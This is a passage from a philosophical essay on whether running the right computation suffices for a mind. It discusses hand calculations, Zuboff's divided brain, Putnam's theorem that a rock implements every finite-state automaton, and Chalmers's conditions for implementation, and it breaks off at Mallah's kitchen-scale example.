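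A person doing one operation every second, without sleep, would complete about 32 billion in a thousand years. A chip that does a trillion operations a second would take about three hundredths of a second. One clerk working for a thousand years would probably not finish the computation for a second of human experience, but this doesn't affect the argument, because a larger team or more time would be enough.

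A computationalist can answer that the clerk and the paper together form a slow but real process. What the clerk writes on one line depends on what is on the line above, just as one voltage in a chip depends on another. The clerk's role is closer to that of the electric current in a computer, and the computationalist does not claim that the clerk feels what the calculation is about or that the paper alone is conscious. On this view, if the clerk stops working for a while, the process pauses and the simulated person notices no gap.

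Vasco and a commenter named Toby argued about whether slowness matters. Toby pointed out that if everything in your brain slowed down, your experiences would take longer without becoming unreal, and that this happens, as seen from Earth, to a traveller on a very fast spaceship. Vasco objected that the traveller's brain runs at its normal speed as measured on board, so the better comparison is a brain that has slowed down by its own clock. The nearest example, he said, is a frozen brain, which he doesn't believe is conscious. He is right about the spaceship, but a frozen brain has more or less stopped, whereas a hand calculation hasn't. A computationalist can argue without either example, because the definition of a run contains no durations, and few people who think a program could be conscious on a fast computer would expect it to stop being conscious on one half as fast.

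Vasco rejects the view mainly because digital computers only perform operations such as AND, OR and NOT, and he does not see how any set of these could be conscious. Toby replied that if the brain obeys the known laws of physics, someone could in principle simulate yours on paper, and the simulation would hold all your opinions. He finds it easier to believe that the paper system is conscious than that this person would never have existed. Vasco answered that pen and paper could reproduce a computer's algorithm but only a brain's inputs and outputs, so his doubts about computers don't extend to people. That may hold for a simulation that copies only behaviour, but one that followed every neuron would also reproduce much of what happens between input and output. Vasco would then have to say which missing part matters.

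(They also disagreed about whether such a simulation is possible. Vasco divided the volume of a brain by the smallest volume that physicists usually consider, the Planck volume, and got about 10¹⁰¹ bits, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Toby thought that a coarser approximation would do, and that a thought experiment about doing a computer's work by hand was never practical anyway.)

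The Co-Sentience Initiative adds that an experience produced on paper would have no causal relevance to itself or anything else. This is true of the finished record but seems wrong about the calculation. If the simulated person says "ouch", the clerk writes that word because of marks made earlier, and an onlooker who reads it may ask the clerk to stop. If the objection is that the marks cause everything and the experience causes nothing, it applies equally to voltages and neurons.

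Antognini's version of the thought experiment uses rocks instead of ink. It comes from an XKCD cartoon in which a man stranded in an endless desert simulates the universe by rearranging rocks. Antognini asks whether accidentally kicking one of them aside would kill someone. The kick might harm someone in the simulation if the man is still calculating, because it changes every configuration that depends on that rock. If he has finished and left, it only moves a rock. Antognini concedes that a theory can have implausible consequences and still be true.

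The website lists the same concession as a reply to its own argument, on the grounds that modern physics is full of strange claims that turned out to be correct. It adds that anyone who accepts conscious paper for this reason can't dismiss *panpsychism*, the view that consciousness is everywhere, merely because it sounds strange. Another reply on the list is that consciousness requires a minimum intensity, with enough computation happening in a small enough space and time. That would exclude the clerk and might be testable. But someone would have to explain why intensity matters, and the theory would lose some of its original appeal, which was that only the pattern of the computation counts.

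Percy (2024), who leads the project, argues in a draft paper that the computational theories he examines all have trouble keeping three commitments together: the computation has a causal role, the material doesn't matter, and minds are not nearly everywhere. Computations on paper illustrate the difficulty. Counting a written record as conscious weakens the causal role and means accepting more minds. Requiring a certain intensity makes the material matter, because ink and rocks are slow. Counting the hand calculation as conscious but not the record seems to keep all three commitments, provided the theory can explain what the record lacks. Percy doesn't think arguments of principle can fully settle the matter, and he allows that some more complex algorithms may avoid the problem.

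### Taking a brain apart

Long before this website, philosophers and novelists started with a working mind and removed one physical relation at a time to try to find out what the record lacks.

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain*, published in the anthology *The Mind's I* in 1981, describes a book with a page for each of Einstein's neurons. The numbers on each page specify how that neuron responds to signals and which others it affects. A patient reader can convert a question into signals, follow their effects from page to page, and convert the result back into Einstein's answer. The book has no living tissue or physical connections between neurons, and the neurons can't fire at the same time because the reader can look up only one page at a time. But each result still depends on earlier ones, so the book and its reader together make up a hand calculation.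 When closed, the book holds a starting configuration and a compact form of the rule, but no run or list of every transition, so it doesn't exactly match any of the four arrangements.

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, a short story from the same anthology, removes the dependence. A young man's body is rotting away, so his friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and give it pleasant experiences by stimulating its neurons. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The friends plan to connect the halves with wires so that they no longer need to touch, but signals would take slightly too long to cross. They instead fit each half with a cartridge that plays the signals it *would* have received from the other. Neither half now affects the other, so they don't need to face each other, be in the same building, or even run on the same day.

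At each stage, a worrier named Cassander objects that the friends may have removed something essential. They always answer with some version of the argument that the neurons couldn't detect the change, and that a mouth connected to the brain would report the same experience.

The answer about the mouth is reasonable for the wires but not for the cartridges. While wires connect the halves, damage to one half can change what a mouth connected to the other half says. Once the cartridges are in place, the mouth would give the same cheerful report even if the other half were dead, because a cartridge only replays signals that someone has already worked out.

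This suggests that the friends should have stopped at the wires, but the story makes it hard to say exactly what goes wrong afterwards. The first cut leaves most of the dependence in place, because billions of neurons within each half still affect one another in the normal way. The friends' successors then divide the halves again and again. After ten centuries, every neuron has its own bath and cartridge, billions of people across the galaxy look after them, and the whole brain is a replay. If dependence is what matters, the experience must have faded or stopped along the way, but no particular cut seems to be where that happened.

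At the end of Zuboff's story, an operator called Spoilar replaces a worn-out neuron and realises that a single neuron could stand in for all neurons of its type. If the order of the firings doesn't matter either, one neuron of each type firing once would provide every possible experience. The neurons in anybody's head already do that, so the project is pointless. But if so little is needed for an experience, Spoilar's own experiences could exist without the brains and laboratories he believes in, and he has no reason to trust the physiology that led him to this conclusion. He can see no way out unless Cassander was right to some extent, and Zuboff ends the story without settling whether he was.

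Zuboff's operators separate the parts of a brain in space but keep its firings in order. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) removes the order as well. A character experiments with a software copy of himself, which counts aloud while computers calculate the moments of its life out of order and in places far apart. The copy notices nothing unusual. The character concludes that the computers are unnecessary too, because states scattered through the dust of the universe already fit together into the same life.

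We should be careful about what the copy's report proves. The copy would say "seven" after remembering "six" whatever the order of the calculations, because its state includes the memory. But to calculate the seventh second before the third, the computers need the state at the start of the seventh, which someone can ordinarily get only by calculating the first six. Each scattered moment may involve real computing, but the links between the moments are like Zuboff's cartridges. The dust has no such links, and only a mapping puts its states in order.

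### Is every process a static pattern?

The simplest objection to counting a written record as a computation is that computing requires change, and nothing on a finished sheet changes. But relativity is often taken to support a picture in which past, present and future all exist together in one four-dimensional object. Tegmark used this picture to find moving things in unchanging structures, and Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) also defends a static picture of time. If that picture is right, the clerk's calculation is a static pattern too, and the objection would exclude every computer and every brain.

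We could reject the four-dimensional picture and say that time really passes. But then whether a laptop computes would depend on a dispute about the nature of time, which seems implausible. A more modest reply keeps the picture and explains change as a difference between stages. In four dimensions, the calculation consists of different configurations at different times, while the finished sheet consists of four rows side by side, each unchanged for as long as the paper lasts. This gives a clear sense in which the calculation changes and the sheet doesn't, but the flip-book changes in the same sense. We would also need a reason why the stages should be arranged in time instead of space, because the definition of a run requires only that they have an order.

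Looking at what connects the stages seems more promising. Given the clerk, the instructions and the row for C₀, the laws of physics make it very likely that the row for C₁ will appear next. Given only the row for C₀ on the finished sheet, they make it likely that the same row will still be there tomorrow, but they imply nothing about the row below. A misprint in the row below would break no law of nature. If a laptop went from C₀ to the wrong configuration, some physical event, such as a fault or a cosmic ray, would have to explain it. This kind of physical connection can hold between the stages of a static object, so a defender of computational sufficiency can accept the four-dimensional picture and still say what a printed list lacks.

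The flip-book's complete physical state, including the pages that have not yet fallen, also makes the next picture very likely. The defender therefore has to require that the next configuration depend on the *current* configuration, through the parts that represent it, and not just on some other part of the system. Causal accounts of implementation try to make this requirement precise. This requirement leads to a further difficulty, which Maudlin (1989) illustrates in *Computation and Consciousness* with a machine that replays a run while the parts that could handle other cases stay idle.

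Philosophers who follow David Hume deny that laws of nature connect things. They regard a law as a summary of regularities across all of space and time. On that view, the clerk's rows depend on one another because similar situations elsewhere turn out similarly. The printed rows do not, because rows are sometimes misprinted without the later rows changing. The difference between a calculation and its record would then lie partly in events far from both. A Humean can accept this for computing, as for every other causal process, but it is harder to believe that whether someone is in pain depends on what happens in distant galaxies.

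## Does every rock run every program?

A defender of computational sufficiency can require each configuration to depend on the one before it, but the simple mapping account does not require this. It requires only a mapping *f* such that whenever the system is in a physical state *p*, and the computation goes from *f*(*p*) to a state *m*, the system goes into a state that *f* maps to *m*. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes the account as attractive because we already understand mappings that preserve structure and because the same definition fits many kinds of abstract machine.

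A rock's temperature can take infinitely many values, while the adding machine with a ten-cell tape has only 20,480 configurations, so the mapping usually sorts the physical states into groups and pairs each group with one computational state. Engineers do the same when they count every voltage in a certain range as a 1. But the account doesn't restrict which physical states may share a group, which is why it counts rocks as computers.

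The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from a temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. We can compare the rock to a machine that has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them at every step. If we map T and T + 2 to 0, and T + 1 and T + 3 to 1, the rock goes through 0101, as the machine does. On the simple mapping account, the rock has carried out the machine's computation. If we instead map all four temperatures to 0, the same rock implements a machine that stays in state 0.

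### A pail of water and a wall

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss proposed a more ambitious example in the 1970s, and William Lycan published it in 1981. A pail of water in the sun looks still, but a huge number of microscopic processes are going on inside it. Lycan asks whether this activity might, by chance, realise a human program for a short time. If it did, anyone who thinks the right program is enough for a mind would have to say the pail briefly had a mind.

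Lycan's question also assumes "suitable correlations" between events in the water and the program's symbols. If we can choose any correlations we like, the match doesn't depend on chance, so we can't dismiss the example just because the odds are small.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle claims that "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program", an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would implement every program, including any that a brain implements. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, points out that Searle offers no proof and does not clearly separate this claim from the weaker one that every object is a digital computer under some description.

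The philosopher Jack Copeland gave a proof in 1996, although he rejects the conclusion. Scheutz describes the proof in *Do Walls Compute After All?*. We take a real computer that is running WordStar and record the contents of its registers (small stores for the numbers it is working on) at every step. We then choose parts of the wall to stand for the registers, and short intervals of time to stand for the steps. In each interval, we label each part of the wall with what the corresponding register contained at that step. The labels change exactly as the program requires because we copied them from the computer. The proof even allows a different part of the wall to stand for the same register from one moment to the next.

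### Putnam's theorem

In 1967, Putnam remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton "under some description". In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he gave a theorem with a stronger conclusion, that every ordinary open system implements every *finite-state automaton* without input or output. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states, each treated as having no parts. The ten-cell adding machine becomes one if we count each of its configurations as a state. It has no input, because the tape is part of the starting configuration and nothing reaches the machine afterwards.

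The proof uses the rock's *total state*, a complete physical description of it at one instant. Putnam assumes that an open system is never in the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock always reach it and keep changing its state slightly. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system repeat a state. The theorem would then cover only systems that don't repeat states, which would still be a strong result.

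The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. Take the period from 12:00 to 12:07 and cut it into seven intervals of a minute. Each interval includes its first instant but not its last, so no instant belongs to two of them.
2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. No total state is in two collections, because none occurs twice.
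3. Write down what the automaton does. Putnam's example switches between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Group s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ together and map them to A. Group s₂, s₄ and s₆ together and map them to B.

Under this mapping, the rock has gone through ABABABA. Putnam needs to assume that the rock is never in the same total state twice. If it were in exactly the same state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that state would belong to both groups, and the mapping would have to assign it both A and B.

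The same construction works for any automaton without input, because its starting state determines its whole sequence of states. We can write out the sequence, assign one interval to each step, and group the intervals assigned to the same state. In the table below, C₀ to C₃ are the adding machine's configurations when it starts from 11, and D₀ to D₅ are its configurations when it starts from 1111. The machine stays in its last configuration after it halts.

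| Minute beginning | The rock's states | Putnam's automaton | Adding machine from 11 | Adding machine from 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | C₀ | D₀ |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | C₁ | D₁ |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | C₂ | D₂ |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | C₃ | D₃ |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | C₃ | D₄ |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | C₃ | D₅ |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | C₃ | D₅ |

The rock goes through all three sequences in the same seven minutes. A longer run only needs shorter intervals, about 0.42 nanoseconds each for a trillion steps. Chalmers thinks some critics misread Putnam when they complain that his states change with time. Whether a total state belongs to A depends only on the state itself, and Putnam uses the clock only to identify the states he means.

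*Computation Implementation Cognition* points out that if computational sufficiency is also true, every rock, chair and planet has the kind of cognition that we do.

### What the theorem establishes about a single run

The theorem is less dramatic when stated carefully. If a system never repeats a total state during some period, then for any finite-state automaton without input, any starting state and any number of steps, we can group the total states the system passed through so that the groups occur in the same order as the states in the automaton's run.

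This claim covers only the states that came up. Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, says that the rock reflects a "trace" (a run) of the automaton, not the automaton itself. The automaton might also have states C, D and E, with rules that take C to D and D to E. Nothing that happened to the rock between 12:00 and 12:07 corresponds to those rules. For the ten-cell adding machine started from 11, the rock matches four entries of the full table (including the one that takes C₃ to itself) and none of the other 20,476.

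Whether matching one run amounts to implementing the automaton depends on how we read "whenever" in the simple mapping account. In elementary logic, "whenever the rock is in state *p*, it goes into state *q*" is true if the rock is never in state *p*. We could therefore map one total state that the rock never enters, perhaps one in which it is molten, to C, and map other unused states to D and E. The rules for C and D then hold because no case ever violates them, and the rock implements the whole automaton. Chalmers reads the condition more strictly, so that it also covers what *would* happen. If the rock were in the molten state mapped to C, it would have to go into one mapped to D, and there is no reason to expect that it would.

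On the strict reading, even the transition from A to B is doubtful. Putnam argues that being in state A caused the rock to go into state B. He says a mathematically omniscient being that knew the rock was in state A at a certain time, and knew the conditions at its surface then, could work out the rock's total state. Given the surface conditions at later times, it could also work out everything the rock would do next. Chalmers objects to the use of information about later times, since anyone with enough mathematical ability could predict what the rock will do in the next minute if told everything that will affect it. But an implementation should make the right transition reliably, and a slightly different breeze at 12:01 might have taken the rock into a state outside both groups.

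Putnam's theorem therefore defeats the simple mapping account on the weak reading of "whenever", and it doesn't show that any rock meets the strict one. (The strict reading is not a complete solution, though, since Chalmers shows that objects with a few undemanding extra features can meet it for any automaton without input.)

### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

Putnam recognised that his theorem does not extend directly to systems that receive input, such as people and most useful computers. We can group a rock's internal states however we like, but we can't freely choose what counts as its inputs and outputs. He therefore argued for the weaker result that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements *every* automaton with those inputs and outputs, because we can still choose how to map its internal states.

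Chalmers shows how strong Putnam's claim still is by comparing two automata. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other runs a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the result. The two behave identically, so if Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also tests for primes.

Putnam concluded that *functionalism* would imply *behaviourism* if it were correct. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is its role among inputs, outputs and other internal states. Functionalists usually contrast this with behaviourism, on which having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways. They appeal to internal organisation, which is supposed to distinguish someone who is in pain from someone who merely acts like it. But if everything with the right behaviour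 automatically has the right internal organisation too, requiring that organisation adds nothing to requiring the behaviour.

Shagrir points out that this depends on what counts as an input or an output. If a functionalist defines inputs and outputs by their role, as internal states are defined, we can map them just as freely, and almost every object again implements every automaton. If the functionalist defines them physically, for example as sounds and movements, the rock no longer qualifies, but then only inputs and outputs distinguish it from a brain, so internal organisation does not distinguish the two under either definition.

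But the weaker result has the same flaw as the original theorem. Its mapping covers only the inputs that the system actually received. Suppose the system received 7, and we labelled its internal states as the steps of testing whether 7 is prime. If it had received 8 instead, the prime-testing automaton would have gone through different steps, but the system's internal states might have been the same. Chalmers requires that an implementation would also have responded correctly to inputs it didn't receive, and Putnam's construction does not guarantee this.

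Chalmers adds another route from functionalism to behaviourism that doesn't involve rocks. A standard theorem about finite-state automata implies that any two with the same input-output behaviour also implement a common simpler one. In the example, both automata implement a machine with a single state that always outputs zero. Suppose that, when a simpler automaton is enough to produce all of a system's behaviour, the system's mental life comes from the simpler automaton, and the extra structure is only an implementation detail. Two systems that behave alike would then always be mentally alike. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to reject the supposition or stop describing minds as finite-state automata. I think the supposition is easy to reject. Someone who does long multiplication in their head and someone who remembers the answer may say the same thing, but the difference between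 them is more than an implementation detail.

### Are the groups too strange to count?

Putnam's state A includes the rock's total states just after 12:00 and just after 12:06, but not the ones just after 12:01. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that such a collection is not a genuine physical state, because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The distinction would need to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, is more hopeful and proposes a constraint meant to help specify when two physical states non-trivially implement the same computational state.

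The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made a more definite suggestion in 2009. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires physical states grouped together to be physically similar. This requirement seems to exclude the rock in the sun, since T is closer to T + 1, which we put in the other group, than to T + 2. It also counts against Putnam's grouping for ABABABA if the rock changes steadily over the seven minutes.

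But the similarity requirement does much less to rule out the adding machine. In the table, C₀, C₁ and C₂ each correspond to a single minute and C₃ to one unbroken stretch. If the rock changes slowly, the states within each group are all very similar. The same is true of any run that halts. A machine that returned to an earlier configuration would repeat the same steps forever, so a machine that halts never repeats a configuration before halting, and Putnam's method gives each configuration its own interval. Requiring similarity would therefore exclude an automaton that alternates endlessly but allow every computation that finishes.

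Godfrey-Smith suggests combining his similarity requirement with others about causes and the location of separate parts. The similarity requirement would then exclude more, because a single cell of a tape may go from blank to 1 and back to blank even if the whole configuration never recurs. We would still have to decide which similarities matter. When a laptop is in the same configuration on a cold morning and a hot afternoon, almost every atom is in a different position. An engineer can tell us to ignore those differences and look at certain voltages, but she knows which voltages matter because she already knows what the laptop computes and how.

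### A mapping made after the run

Copeland mainly objects that the wall is matched to a computation in the wrong order. To describe a real computer, he argues, we first identify its physical states and decide what each represents, then keep that mapping fixed while the description generates the computer's later states. With the wall, we start from a computation that has already taken place elsewhere and divide the wall into states that fit it. According to Scheutz, Copeland also objects that the mapping applies only to one stretch of time and doesn't support any conclusions about what the wall would have done in other circumstances.

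The date on which someone makes a mapping can't be what matters, though. If archaeologists found a lost civilisation's computer and worked out its code a thousand years after its last run, they would conclude that it had computed. Nor would labelling a rock in advance make it any more of a computer. The adding machine's run from 11 is so short that we could work it out before noon and announce that whatever states the rock goes through in the first minute after noon will count as C₀.

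Unlike our mapping of the rock, the archaeologists' mapping also works for runs they didn't use to construct it. If they repaired the machine and gave it a new problem, they could read off the answer. Ours stops at 12:07, and to extend it we would have to work out the next configuration ourselves. This difference supports Copeland's complaint about other circumstances more than his complaint about the order.

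Scheutz is not satisfied with either. He distinguishes between a program that *could* run on an object and one that *is* running on it. If we only want to know what is running between 12:00 and 12:07, the mapping needs to cover only those seven minutes. He also extends Putnam's construction to automata with input by treating conditions at an object's boundary as its inputs, and he argues that the resulting mapping satisfies both of Copeland's conditions. He treats inputs more freely than Putnam thought legitimate. Scheutz takes his example to show that nobody yet has an adequate account of implementation, not that the wall computes.

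### Where does the computing happen?

Many people feel that in these examples the mapping, rather than the rock, supplies the computation. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009), John Norton described a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak. Norton was ready to believe that a falling rock computes, but not that the rock was enough by itself. He guessed that the map from the rock to the computation would have to be as richly structured as a computer.

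*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a LessWrong post (Manheim, 2024), argues similarly that if a rock can implement a computation in Putnam's way, so can a list of consecutive whole numbers. We can learn which configuration each number stands for only by running the machine somewhere else, as with the counter meant to replace the dormant machine. It is therefore misleading to say that the computation happens in the numbers or the rock.

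In the comments, Manheim describes how we might map a sandstorm to a mind, and a small example shows what is wrong with the mapping. Suppose we describe the sand with the digits 0110 and want them to stand for a mental state with the code 1011. We make a key by comparing the two strings digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 1101. If we change the digits of 0110 wherever the key has a 1, we get 1011. We make another key in the same way for the mind's next state, so we have to know that state already. The sand could have been in any arrangement, because a different key would have given the same mental state.

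One commenter objected that the mapping has no effect on the popcorn (Johnson's version of the rock) and only describes what it did anyway. In Searle's Chinese room, by contrast, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese, so the book affects what he does next. The commenter added that if computation is enough for consciousness, it shouldn't matter whether anybody writes the mapping down. And if popcorn needs a mapping before it can compute, the commenter asked, why can a brain be conscious before anyone has mapped its states to a computation?

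Manheim answered that a delay doesn't change where a computation took place. Nerve signals take milliseconds to reach his fingers, but his fingers aren't doing the thinking when he types. He added that we know the neural circuits in a brain are doing work. This is a reasonable description of both cases, but it goes beyond the simple mapping account, which requires only that a suitable mapping exist. Someone who holds that account can agree that *we* learn nothing from the popcorn and still maintain that it computes. To rule this out, Manheim needs a further condition, such as a limit on how complicated the mapping is relative to the computation, and he suggests one.

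He also claims that mapping the states of any Turing machine to whole numbers would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. When another commenter asked why the argument had to cover all Turing machines, he replied that his original claim was about all of them. But Putnam's theorem doesn't require a solution to the halting problem. It concerns finite-state automata over a finite number of steps, and we can find out what such an automaton does in its first million steps by running it that long. We can map the beginning of a Turing machine's run in the same way, even if the machine never halts.

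Another participant thought "refuting" was too strong a word. He argued that the examples show how hard it is to interpret computation objectively, and that a criterion that excludes some interpretations doesn't solve that problem. Manheim conceded that the word might be too strong for the broad claim that we can't know what is computing, though he still thinks that claim is wrong. He maintained that he had refuted the narrower claims about rocks and popcorn, and that he didn't need to define computation to do so, just as we can recognise that something is not on fire without defining fire. This is enough for popcorn, where we already agree on the answer, but computational sufficiency is meant to apply to systems whose minds we disagree about.

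## Which conditions would make implementation an objective fact?

A defender of computational sufficiency needs a definition of implementation that gives the same answer whatever anyone already thinks about the system. Without one, they could not use computation to settle whether an octopus, a patient in a coma or an unfamiliar machine has a mind. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, gives another reason. Cognitive scientists hope to explain minds by the computations that brains implement. If those computations depended on somebody's beliefs or interests, the explanation would rely on there already being minds.

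The best-known attempt at such a definition is in Chalmers's 1996 reply to Putnam. He proposes a condition, finds a trivial object that meets it, strengthens the condition, and then finds another trivial object that meets the stronger version.

### What the system would have done

Chalmers's first condition is counterfactual. Suppose an automaton has a rule that takes state P to state Q. A system implements the automaton only if any physical state mapped to P would cause the system to enter one mapped to Q, and the same holds for every other rule.

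Putnam's rock fails this condition because a breeze could have disrupted the transitions that occurred, and because nothing in the rock corresponds to the rules that were never used. Chalmers compares the condition to a law of nature. If two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual circumstances, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

Putnam had already objected to a different requirement, that the rock would *not* have gone into B if it had not been in A. He argued that such claims depend on which imaginary situations most resemble the actual one, and that resemblance is even vaguer than implementation. Chalmers's condition doesn't depend on resemblance, because it covers all, or at least most, of the situations in which the system is in the given state.

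The words "at least most" leave some room for dispute. Scheutz doubts that we can require counterfactual support at all, since a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field. Chalmers would set aside extraordinary circumstances, and Sprevak expects the standard of reliability to vary with the context. That would threaten the objectivity of implementation if "context" meant somebody's purposes. The choice of standard hardly matters for distinguishing rocks from laptops, because a breeze is enough to upset the rock's transitions and no sensible standard would treat the two alike. Neurons are a harder case, since they often fail to pass a signal on.

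### A clock and a dial

According to Sprevak, Chalmers at first thought that the counterfactual condition was enough by itself to answer Putnam, and many other philosophers agreed. Chalmers proves in the 1996 paper that the condition is not enough.

His counterexample needs a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many possible positions that stays in whichever one it starts in. Neither is rare. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial, and Sprevak points out that we could put a wristwatch inside the object.

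We write [*i*, *j*] for the state in which the clock has reached step *i* and the dial is at position *j*. With the dial at 1, we map [1, 1] to the adding machine's configuration C₀, [2, 1] to C₁, [3, 1] to C₂, and everything after that to C₃. So far this is Putnam's construction with a better clock. We then choose a configuration we have not yet mapped, such as D₀, in which the machine starts on the tape 1111, and map [1, 2] to D₀, [2, 2] to D₁ and so on. If any configurations are left over, we use dial position 3, and we continue until all 20,480 configurations of the ten-cell machine have a physical state.

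If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through D₀ to D₅, because the clock would still have ticked and the dial would have stayed put. A breeze would have made no difference. The object therefore meets the counterfactual condition in full, and the same method works for any finite-state automaton without input. (A clock that stops has a last state with no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain one.)

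Chalmers concludes that automata without input are unsuitable for describing a mind. Each state has exactly one successor, so the states form a few sequences that end in loops, and a clock with a dial already has that structure. A person's later states would have been different if something else had happened to them. Chalmers remarks that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

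### Inputs, and a notebook to record them

An automaton with input can branch. Its rules give the next state and the output for each pair of a state and an input, so an implementation must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. The clock doesn't meet this requirement, because it ticks the same way whether the input is 7 or 8.

The inputs also have to be of a particular physical type, such as key presses for a word processor. Otherwise, changes at an object's surface could count as inputs, as in Scheutz's version of the wall.

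Someone might object that a person who can't see, hear or move still has a mind. Chalmers answers that we can draw the system's boundary further in and count signals arriving at the optic nerve or the visual cortex as inputs. Even if no signals arrive, the brain would respond to them if they did.

His next counterexample is a box with a dial and a notebook in which it lists all its inputs. The box outputs zero whatever the input. He proves that it implements the automaton that tests whether numbers are prime but always outputs zero.

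Suppose the prime-tester receives a number and then tries one divisor at each tick. If the box receives 7 and two ticks, its notebook contains "7, tick, tick", and we map this list to the state in which the tester has tried 2 and 3. If the box had received 8 and one tick, the notebook would have contained "8, tick", which we map to the state in which the tester has found that 2 divides 8. Different histories always leave different lists, so we never have to map one list to two states. Whatever arrives next, the list grows by one item, and we have already mapped the longer list to the state the tester would enter. The outputs match because both devices always output zero. If the tester has states it can't reach from its usual starting state, we assign them to other dial positions.

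The proof works for any automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the box. So if having a mind depends only on implementing the right finite-state automaton, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances must be mentally alike, provided that each carries a video camera and a dial. Functionalism would then differ from behaviourism only in requiring the camera and dial, although functionalists had hoped to say more about minds than behaviourists do.

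A similar problem arises with the lookup table that Block described in 1981. His imaginary machine holds a conversation by finding the entry for everything said so far and giving the reply stored there. Block used it to argue that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, since the machine only repeats what its programmers worked out in advance. The table can be drawn as a tree that branches at every input, with an output at each branching point. Each place in the tree records the inputs so far, so the table may implement *every* automaton with the same behaviour, including whichever one is supposed to make us intelligent. Chalmers isn't sure it does, because any real table ends and has no transitions after that, but he adds that human lives end too. The table would also have to be enormous. With only two possible inputs at each step, a hundred steps lead to about 10³⁰ final entries,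 while the box's notebook needs a hundred lines.

The notebook never affects what the box does, so we could require every part of an implementation to have some effect on its output. Chalmers leaves this possibility open, but points out that the requirement would also exclude a genuine prime-tester that always outputs zero, because it goes through calculations that never affect its output.

### States with parts

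In all these examples, the mapping treats a whole state as one unit. Chalmers therefore uses the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with finitely many possible values. The rule determines each component's next value from the old list and the inputs. For example, the ten-cell adding machine has twelve components: its ten cells, the position of its head and its internal state.

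To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component and a mapping from each region's states to its component's values. For every combination of values and inputs, the corresponding physical states and inputs must cause the regions to enter states that map to the values the rule gives.

A small machine without input shows how much harder this is. It has three components, *x*, *y* and *z*, each either 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *z*. The new *z* is 1 if the old *x* and *y* were different, and 0 if they were the same.

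| *x y z* now | *x y z* next |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 011 | 111 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 111 | 110 |

If we treat each row as a single state, a clock and a dial are enough to implement the machine. Starting from 001, the machine passes through seven states and returns to 001, while 000 leads only to itself. We can map the clock's successive states to the loop when the dial is in one position, and to 000 when it is in another.

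Now suppose that *x*, *y* and *z* each need their own region. We could use three clocks that tick together, and map the first clock's states to the values that *x* takes around the loop, the second's to those of *y*, and the third's to those of *z*. Left alone, the clocks give the right sequence. But the condition also covers what would happen if we reset one of them. Suppose that when the clocks read 001, we move the first one forward two steps, to a state that stands for 1, so they now read 101. According to the table, 011 should come next, but the clocks go to 010, because resetting the first doesn't affect the other two.

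The *z* region can take the right value only if it responds to whether the *x* and *y* regions differ. The rule for this machine has eight rows, and each row is a test of this kind. With twenty two-valued components there would be more than a million tests, and with a thousand there would be about 10³⁰¹.

Chalmers admits that a false implementation is still possible in principle. If every region copied the complete contents of *all* the regions at every step, any combination would leave a unique trace everywhere, and we could map the traces to whatever values the rule requires. Giving each region its own notebook of inputs wouldn't work, for the same reason that the three clocks don't. With three components, copying everything would triple the size of each region at every step. After a hundred steps, each region would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as large. A system with as many components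 as a brain would reach the edge of the universe in the number of steps that a brain takes in a fraction of a second.

This is Chalmers's estimate of what it would take to meet the condition through a clever mapping alone. He thinks the estimate removes the practical threat, but he would still like to exclude the exploding system in principle, because it seems to lack the right causal structure. One of his suggestions is to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves working this out as a challenge.

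### How far do the objections succeed?

Sprevak argues that even this final version fails to block the triviality arguments. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah gives an example of how a small, ordinary object can meet the condition too easily. Eight weights of 1, 2, 4 grams and so on up to 128 each have their own place on a kitchen scale. Each place counts as the binary digit 1 if its weight is present and 0 if it is missing. The pointer shows the total, between 0 and 255 grams. We map every prime reading to "prime" and every other reading to "not prime".

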